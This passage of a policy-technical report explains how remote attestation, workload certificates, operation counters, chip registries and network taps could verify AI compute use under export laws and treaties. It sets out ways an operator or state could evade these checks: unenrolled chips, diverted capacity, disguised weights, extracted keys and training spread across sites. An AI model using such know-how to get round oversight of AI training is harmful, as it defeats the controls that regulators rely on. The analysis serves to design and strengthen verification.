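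The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could implement the requirements. Foster had nothing from NVIDIA in writing, and the company did not comment. NVIDIA's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on neoclouds two weeks later weakens the claim that rough, country-level checks are infeasible, but it is weaker evidence that a ping could withstand a dishonest owner.

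By July 2026, legislators were proposing to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the package. Congress had not yet released the defence bill's text, so the Act was not law and its requirements could still change.

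### Workload certificates

A chip in the right country can still be training a model that breaks an agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how states could check uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. They distinguish the uses a state declares, which must be accurately described and within the rules, from uses it does not declare. One of their tools for checking declared uses is the workload certificate, a record of what a machine ran, backed by security features in the chip.

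Suppose a developer declares a training run and supplies hashes of the program, the starting model and the data. When the servers start, their firmware measures the system software, which loads programs onto the chips. The system software can check the chips' memory and the routines they execute against the declaration. At the end of the run, the server signs a record containing the hashes of the program, the data and the finished model. An inspector checks the measurement of the system software before relying on this record. If each record also includes the starting model's hash, the inspector can trace a model from one run to the next.

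In the RFC's terms, the servers are the Attester, the chip makers are the Endorsers, the inspectorate is the Verifier, and the other states in the agreement are the Relying Parties. Someone must also supply Reference Values for the system software. That role matters more here than in a cloud contract, because whoever approves a version of the software decides what the certificates can detect.

Some commercial services already do part of this. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how Tinfoil, which runs AI models in confidential virtual machines, ties each machine's configuration file to its launch measurement. A small program runs first, enforces that configuration, fetches the GPUs' attestations and adds the outcomes to the signed report. The essay was written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit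 that works on risks from advanced AI, and does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. Tinfoil's report describes how the server was set up, so a certificate for a month of training would also need a reliable record of the work done after that.

Two systems can produce the same measurement but behave differently if the measurement omits something that affects behaviour. The security firm Trail of Bits found this kind of gap to be a major source of vulnerabilities when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. Feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments can all change what a program does, so the measurement has to include them. Hashing a model raises similar problems. Developers often compress a model's weights as they load it, and a hash computed before that step would cover the file on disk but not the model in the chip's memory. Two quite different models could also share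 a hash, even with a sound hash function, if the rules do not fix the order of the weights.

Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of identifying code, models and data that a developer is trying to disguise, even when the system software is trustworthy. A developer could declare a large file as training data when it holds the weights (the learned numbers) of a second model. The hash would match the declaration because the developer computed it from that file, so the inspector would have to look at how the program uses the file.

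Gloria Z suggests random checks on declared work. For a model in use, a declaration might state that at a given time a server used model M on input X to produce output Y, with hashes in place of the contents. An auditor picks some declarations, and the company reruns them inside a confidential virtual machine to show that M produces Y from X. Another check relies on response time, as the location test does. The auditor sends a GPU a quick calculation that requires the declared model's weights, and a GPU that does not already hold those weights in memory cannot return the result in time.

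According to Baker and colleagues, security features in chips would give inspectors the clearest view of how the chips are used, but this approach raises severe security problems and might require states to replace insecure chips. They also separate verification from the choice of rules. A certificate might show that a model stayed under a limit on training operations, but not that the limit prevents the harm its drafters wanted to prevent.

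### Reporting a property without revealing the model

A hash identifies a model but doesn't show what the model can do. Someone has to test the model to learn whether it gives useful help with biological weapons, and a developer may be unwilling to give the weights to a foreign inspector. O'Gara and colleagues propose that hardware could let auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights.

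For example, a developer and a regulator might agree on a testing program and each compile it from the same source code. If the compiled copies have the same hash, that hash becomes the Reference Value. A server starts the program in a confidential virtual machine, and both sides request attestation. The developer then releases the key to the model, and the regulator releases the key to the test questions. The program runs the test and signs a message containing the score and a hash of the model, without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the regulator. The server is the Attester, the makers of its processor and GPUs are the Endorsers, and both sides are Relying Parties. They could share a Verifier or each run their own.

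O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a program of this kind could also report the amount of compute, the data, the training techniques and the instances of deployment. Gloria Z applies the idea to models in everyday use. In this proposal, the attested software would pass every request through safety filters, record the computing it used and regularly add a summary to a log that nobody can alter without being detected. A second private system would review conversations that the filters flag. An auditor would examine the code once and then check that servers are still running it, without reading users' conversations.

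The essay's case for this approach is partly economic. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already offer or describe AI services in which a user's device checks the server's attestation before sending any data. An auditor could send the same kind of request, so regulators could use much of the machinery that companies build for their own customers and would not have to wait for new chips. Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a particular model produced an output, but they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

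A program with a broken safety filter can still pass attestation, so what an auditor learns depends on how much of the code the auditor can read. Auditors can connect source code to a hash most securely when anyone can compile the code and get an identical file, but few developers build software that way. AI companies also treat much of the software that runs their models as a trade secret. Gloria Z leaves open whether they could keep that software private and still give auditors enough information to judge it.

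Attesting one program also does not show what else is running on the chip. An auditor may correctly verify a confidential virtual machine while the server's operator starts a second one, with a different model and no monitoring. The attested machine cannot detect the second because the two are isolated from each other. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, that diverts 1% of its capacity. The diverted share performs 10^17 operations per second, so in about 116 days it reaches 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

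### Adding up the operations

To enforce such a threshold, a regulator has to calculate a total:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips actually achieve. Suppose the same 10,000 GPUs run at 40% utilisation for 30 days, which is 2.592 million seconds. They perform

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

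Attestation supports some of these inputs better than others.

| Input | Value | What attestation supports today |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | A count of genuine chips that answered, but not of any that stayed silent |
| Peak rate | 10^15 per second | The chip's model, from which the regulator can look up the rate |
| Utilisation | 40% | Nothing; this needs a new trusted counter |
| Time | 30 days | The dates on which each chip answered, but not how long it worked on a given job |

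Fleet Intelligence collects utilisation figures, but they come from the agent on the customer's server, and the integrity check does not cover them. Monitoring software may also define utilisation as the share of time in which a GPU had any work. A GPU can be fully utilised by that measure and still perform far fewer operations than its peak rate allows.

Without a utilisation figure, a regulator can still calculate the maximum number of operations by assuming 100% utilisation. For these chips, the maximum is 2.59 × 10^25 in the month, provided that 10^15 is their highest rate in any number format (chips generally calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers). The usefulness of this limit depends on the threshold. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The attested chips could not have reached that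 in 30 days, so the regulator could rule out such a run without a counter. They would pass MIRI's threshold of 10^24 at an average utilisation of just 3.9%, and at 40% they would pass it in less than three days. An error of four percentage points in the reported utilisation could therefore hide a run of that size.

A suitable counter would sit in the chip, where neither the driver nor a virtual machine could reset it, and would keep its total through a restart. The chip would sign the total together with a nonce. The difference between two readings taken 30 days apart would be the number of operations performed in that period, including any by a virtual machine that the auditor did not know about. Chips already have performance counters, but Gloria Z points to the CounterSEVeillance attacks, in which researchers used such counters to recover secrets from a confidential virtual machine. A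 monthly total would reveal much less than readings taken while a program runs, but auditors would also find it harder to tell one job from another.

A data centre's total compute does not show how much went into any one model, because ten thousand chips might have worked on a single training run or on thousands of small jobs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest verifying which chips share high-speed connections, since the largest training runs depend on these connections. Encrypting them could help show which chips belong to a cluster. The optional list of switch connections in NVIDIA's GPU Claims could also help with this check. The regulator would still need workload certificates from the chips in that cluster to assign operations to a particular model.

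## Can attestation be trusted when the party being checked owns the machines?

Location checks, workload certificates and operation counters all depend on signatures from hardware in the operator's building. A company that rents a confidential server wants protection from the cloud operator, which sells that protection and so usually wants it to work. Under a treaty, the operator may have something to hide, and its government may be helping it. Such an operator can spend months opening the servers and practising on spare ones.

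When the party being checked owns the machines, a valid token is informative only if the signing key has stayed secret and the organisations that issue the Endorsements and run the Verifier are honest. Every relevant chip must also take part in attestation, and the tokens from individual servers must together describe the whole cluster accurately.

### The signing key

RFC 9334 requires designers to keep the signing key away from the software under examination and, in many cases, away from the device's owner. It describes levels of protection from low to high. At the low end, the operating system only separates one program from another, and a simple device such as a Bluetooth speaker may have no barrier except a sturdy case. A TEE provides moderate protection. High protection requires specialised hardware that resists physical attacks on the chip.

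A key can also leak at the factory. If the manufacturer generates the key outside the chip and copies it in, the key is unencrypted at some point in the process, protected by anything from a secure enclave to a locked door. Encrypting it in transit doesn't remove the risk, because the factory then has to protect the encryption key. A chip that generates its own key avoids this, but the manufacturer must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from that chip. Otherwise, an attacker could get a genuine certificate for their own key.

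Birkholz and colleagues add that physical possession of a device makes various attacks possible. A Verifier may therefore trust a device on its own premises and distrust an identical one elsewhere. In AI governance, the devices sit on the premises of the party being checked, which is the less favourable case.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, recounts how researchers have repeatedly broken the isolation that commercial TEEs rely on to protect secrets. The industry responds by defining the task more narrowly. Citing the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, Ansari reports that confidential computing generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. That is reasonable for a cloud provider that guards its own building and would lose customers after a breach, but it doesn't help when the building's owner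 is the party being checked. Ansari also quotes the research organisation RAND, which found that the security features of NVIDIA's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

The best reply is that physical attacks are hard to scale. Ansari distinguishes commercial cheats, well-resourced non-state groups and states. A company trying to avoid a reporting rule would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware, which signed firmware and secure boot can in principle address. A state has laboratories that can take a chip apart, but even for a state, doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is implausible. Ansari therefore argues for tamper evidence, the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to nuclear material, which requires attacks to leave traces that inspectors can find later. A state's better option would be to compromise the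 supply chain, where one hidden change could affect an entire production run.

This reply is stronger for counting chips than for keeping secrets. If every chip has its own key, an owner who extracts one key can forge Evidence only about that chip, so hiding the work of 1,000 chips takes 1,000 extractions. But confidentiality can fail with a single extracted key. Suppose a regulator releases secret test questions to any machine with valid Evidence. An owner with one genuine key could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one and read the questions. The Verifier could reject that key only after someone discovered the theft.

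### Endorsers and Verifiers

NVIDIA makes the GPUs, supplies their Reference Values and runs the service that checks their Evidence. It could therefore certify a key that no chip holds, list altered firmware as acceptable, or sign a favourable result without looking at the Evidence. Even if NVIDIA is honest, its government could compel it to do these things, or an intruder could steal its keys and do them. RFC 9334 allows one organisation to hold several roles, but tells implementers to check that the expected security still holds "despite the lack of separation".

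Existing designs with more than one Verifier divide the work among them rather than provide a second opinion. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that no single Verifier has the information to check every component of a modern server. In one of its arrangements, a Lead Verifier splits up the Evidence, sends each part to a specialist and combines the findings. In another, the Evidence passes along a chain of Verifiers. The Verifiers in both trust one another completely, and Deshpande and colleagues describe a compromised Lead Verifier as a single point of failure. To get a second opinion, two states could each run a complete Verifier on the same Evidence and accept a finding only if both agree. Both Verifiers would still use the manufacturer's Endorsements and Reference Values, so a false Endorsement would cause the same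 error in each.

A Relying Party can also require the Verifier to pass attestation first, and Deshpande and colleagues recommend that Verifiers require this of each other. The check can reveal altered software in the Verifier, but it requires trusting the maker of the Verifier's processor.

A third remedy, described in an unfinished Open Compute Project draft, is for the data-centre operator to issue its own identity certificates for the devices it receives. The operator checks the vendor's certificate once, when the device arrives, and then uses its own root key to certify a key inside the device. If someone later steals the vendor's signing keys, Verifiers that rely on the operator's root are unaffected.

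In Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, the operator can certify a key that the chip derives partly from a random value programmed into its fuses on arrival. A thief who copied the chip's factory secret in transit would lack that value. The operator can instead certify a key that also depends on the firmware. If the firmware changes, the key changes and the certificate no longer matches it. Restoring the old firmware makes them match again, so the certificate alone does not show what ran in between.

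An operator's own certificates are of little use to others when the operator is the party being checked. But the scheme lets several organisations certify the same device, and an inspectorate could be one of them. Inspectors would examine each chip on delivery and issue their own certificate for it. They would still depend on the vendor during that examination, although they could use other signs that the chip was genuine. The draft does not cover revocation, and its section on confidential computing is empty.

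| Remedy | What it protects against | What a rival state must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| A complete Verifier run by each side | A false finding by one Verifier | The chip, its Endorsements and its Reference Values |
| Attestation of the Verifier | Altered software in the Verifier | The maker of the Verifier's processor |
| Identity certificates from an inspectorate | Later theft or misuse of the vendor's keys | The chip, and the vendor's certificate on the day of issue |

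These remedies might well satisfy a regulator and companies that all trust the chip's maker. They would not satisfy a rival state, even in combination, because each still requires trust in a chip that someone else designed. Cankaya, of MIRI, doubts in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Cankaya also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Inspectors can't settle the matter by examining an AI chip either. According to Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody can feasibly verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and techniques that might do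 so would destroy it.

The inspected state also has reason to distrust the inspectors. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) considers a malicious Verifier or Relying Party that uses attestation to extract device identifiers, sensitive measurements and other details the Attester would not otherwise disclose. RFC 9334 mentions a method that hides which device is answering and proves only that it belongs to a large group. A treaty inspectorate could not use this method in its simplest form, because one chip could answer many times and be counted as many chips. Each chip would need at least a stable pseudonym.

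### Chips that never answer

Suppose an operator has 12,000 AI chips and enrols 10,000 of them. Every enrolled chip answers every request with a validly signed token that reports approved firmware. The inspectorate would find no fault in these tokens, but they would not cover the 2,000 unenrolled chips, a sixth of the fleet.

The missing chips could do a lot of work. At the rate in the earlier example, 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, they perform

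2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^17 operations per second.

They would reach MIRI's proposed threshold of 10^24 in about two weeks. They would reach 10^25, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, in just under five months. A run of 10^26 would take them about four years.

Commercial attestation rarely has to deal with devices that refuse to attest, because refusing means losing access. A laptop that refuses does not get onto the network, and a server that refuses does not get the model key. An owner who already has the model, the data and the chips needs nothing from the inspectorate, so it loses nothing if 2,000 of the chips do not attest.

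A chip registry would record each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips registered to an operator with the number that produce attestation tokens. If the registry lists 12,000 chips and only 10,000 produce tokens, the operator has to explain the other 2,000. Ansari rates registries as achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. The comparison would miss chips that were never registered, such as those sold before the registry began or those a state makes domestically and does not declare.

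Inspectors can also visit. If the extra chips are in the same halls as the enrolled ones, a small random sample is enough to expose them. Each chip an inspector picks has a five-in-six chance of being enrolled, so the chance that n picks all miss the hidden chips is about

(5/6)^n.

For 25 chips this is about 1%. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography to decide how much checking a treaty needs. Under this rule, cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain, so even a few unannounced visits could deter an operator from hiding chips in a declared hall. But if the 2,000 chips are in another building, sampling the declared halls will never find them.

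Inspectors would need other sources to find undeclared buildings. Electricity records, infrared images of waste heat and satellite pictures can point to a data centre, and Harack and colleagues consider such information, together with intelligence operations, crucial in limiting undeclared sites. These methods are better at finding large sites than small ones. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. At a declared site, 12,000 busy chips should draw about a fifth more power than 10,000, but the operator could hide the difference by running the enrolled chips below full load. Inspectors could not check for this without a trusted utilisation counter.

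### From servers to a cluster

Ten thousand GPUs, at eight to a server, produce 1,250 tokens, but adding them up does not show which servers worked together. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and colleagues, 2024) had already listed two related problems as unsolved: how to make remote attestation work for systems spread over many machines, and how to verify which chips belong to the same cluster.

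The composite format that Sun and colleagues proposed in September 2026 solves part of the problem inside one server. All the reports share one fresh nonce, so nobody can combine today's report from the server with last month's report from a GPU. An attacker who stole the server's root-of-trust key could forge the combined token and its labels, but not the signatures of the individual components.

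The format does not cover a cluster. Engineers could in principle add a layer in which one machine sends a single nonce to all 1,250 servers and signs their tokens together. Like the format itself, this layer could not prove where a component physically sits, and a Verifier would still need a trusted list to detect omissions and wrong labels. The operator chooses the labels, which is sensible when a company checks its own data centre. In a treaty inspection, the inspectorate would have to compile the list itself, probably by walking through the halls.

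Signing the tokens together would not show that the servers had worked together either. For that, the Verifier needs reliable information about the network between them. Ansari's survey, relying on older sources, said that confidential computing on GPUs did not support several GPUs at once. The profile from Kostal and colleagues does cover several GPUs, but only within one virtual machine, which is much smaller than a training cluster.

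An operator might also avoid having a recognisable cluster by spreading training across several sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the technique can scale to the largest ones. If it can, inspectors who look for chips with fast connections between them will miss some large training runs. Harack and colleagues assume as a precaution that the technique will scale, and conclude that verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

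### How close the technology is

Ansari's survey rates remote attestation on existing commercial TEEs as a near-term option that needs engineering but no fundamental research. It rates attestation that could withstand a state with physical access as still requiring research and development, along with workload attestation in TEEs and a trusted operation counter on the chip. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. During that time, chip manufacturing may spread to more countries, which would make the mechanisms harder to require.

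Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) applies the same approach to models in use. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of its 20 mechanisms. The paper rates running a model in a TEE that attests each session as a near-term option, roughly two to three years away, and puts a hardware-backed certificate for every output in a category roughly five to ten years away. It rates no mechanism as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of papers and vendor documents. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

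Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could within a few years (their summary assumes five) if they made a serious effort. Much of the difference from Ansari's estimate comes from the hardware, because Harack and colleagues don't rely on new AI chips. One scheme uses the confidential computing features that some chips already have, and the other adds new verification devices to the network, which they think might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. Both schemes also need a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, and inspectors who examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Their estimate is a judgement about what funding and political will could achieve, and they say the cost and difficulty of the network scheme at scale are still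 open questions.

Cankaya's design develops the network approach for states that trust each other very little. It assumes that the operator, its government and every company in the country may be working together. Technicians attach a simple device, called a network tap, to the cable that carries requests into a group of servers and answers out. The tap hashes all the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifying state picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers on the site, some trusted by one state and some by the other. Each side's computers rerun the recorded work, compare the output with the traffic and check whether the model and its use were allowed. A finding leaves the site only if both sides' computers agree on it.

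With this design, the two states don't need a chip they both trust. The operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends out and can confirm that it contains only the agreed hashes. Both sides have to inspect only simple optical parts, such as the splitters that copy the signal and the one-way links that carry it. Random checks can also cover only a small fraction of jobs. If one recorded job in a thousand broke the rules, a random sample of 3,000 jobs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

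The design depends heavily on physical security. From installation onwards, guards, cameras and inspectors have to ensure that no cable bypasses a tap, and Cankaya does not yet specify how to install the system securely. The states would also need a procedure for telling malfunctions from attempts to cheat. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He presents the design as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. The taps record only the servers behind them, so if the operator kept its other 2,000 chips in an undeclared building, inspectors or intelligence services would still have to find that building.
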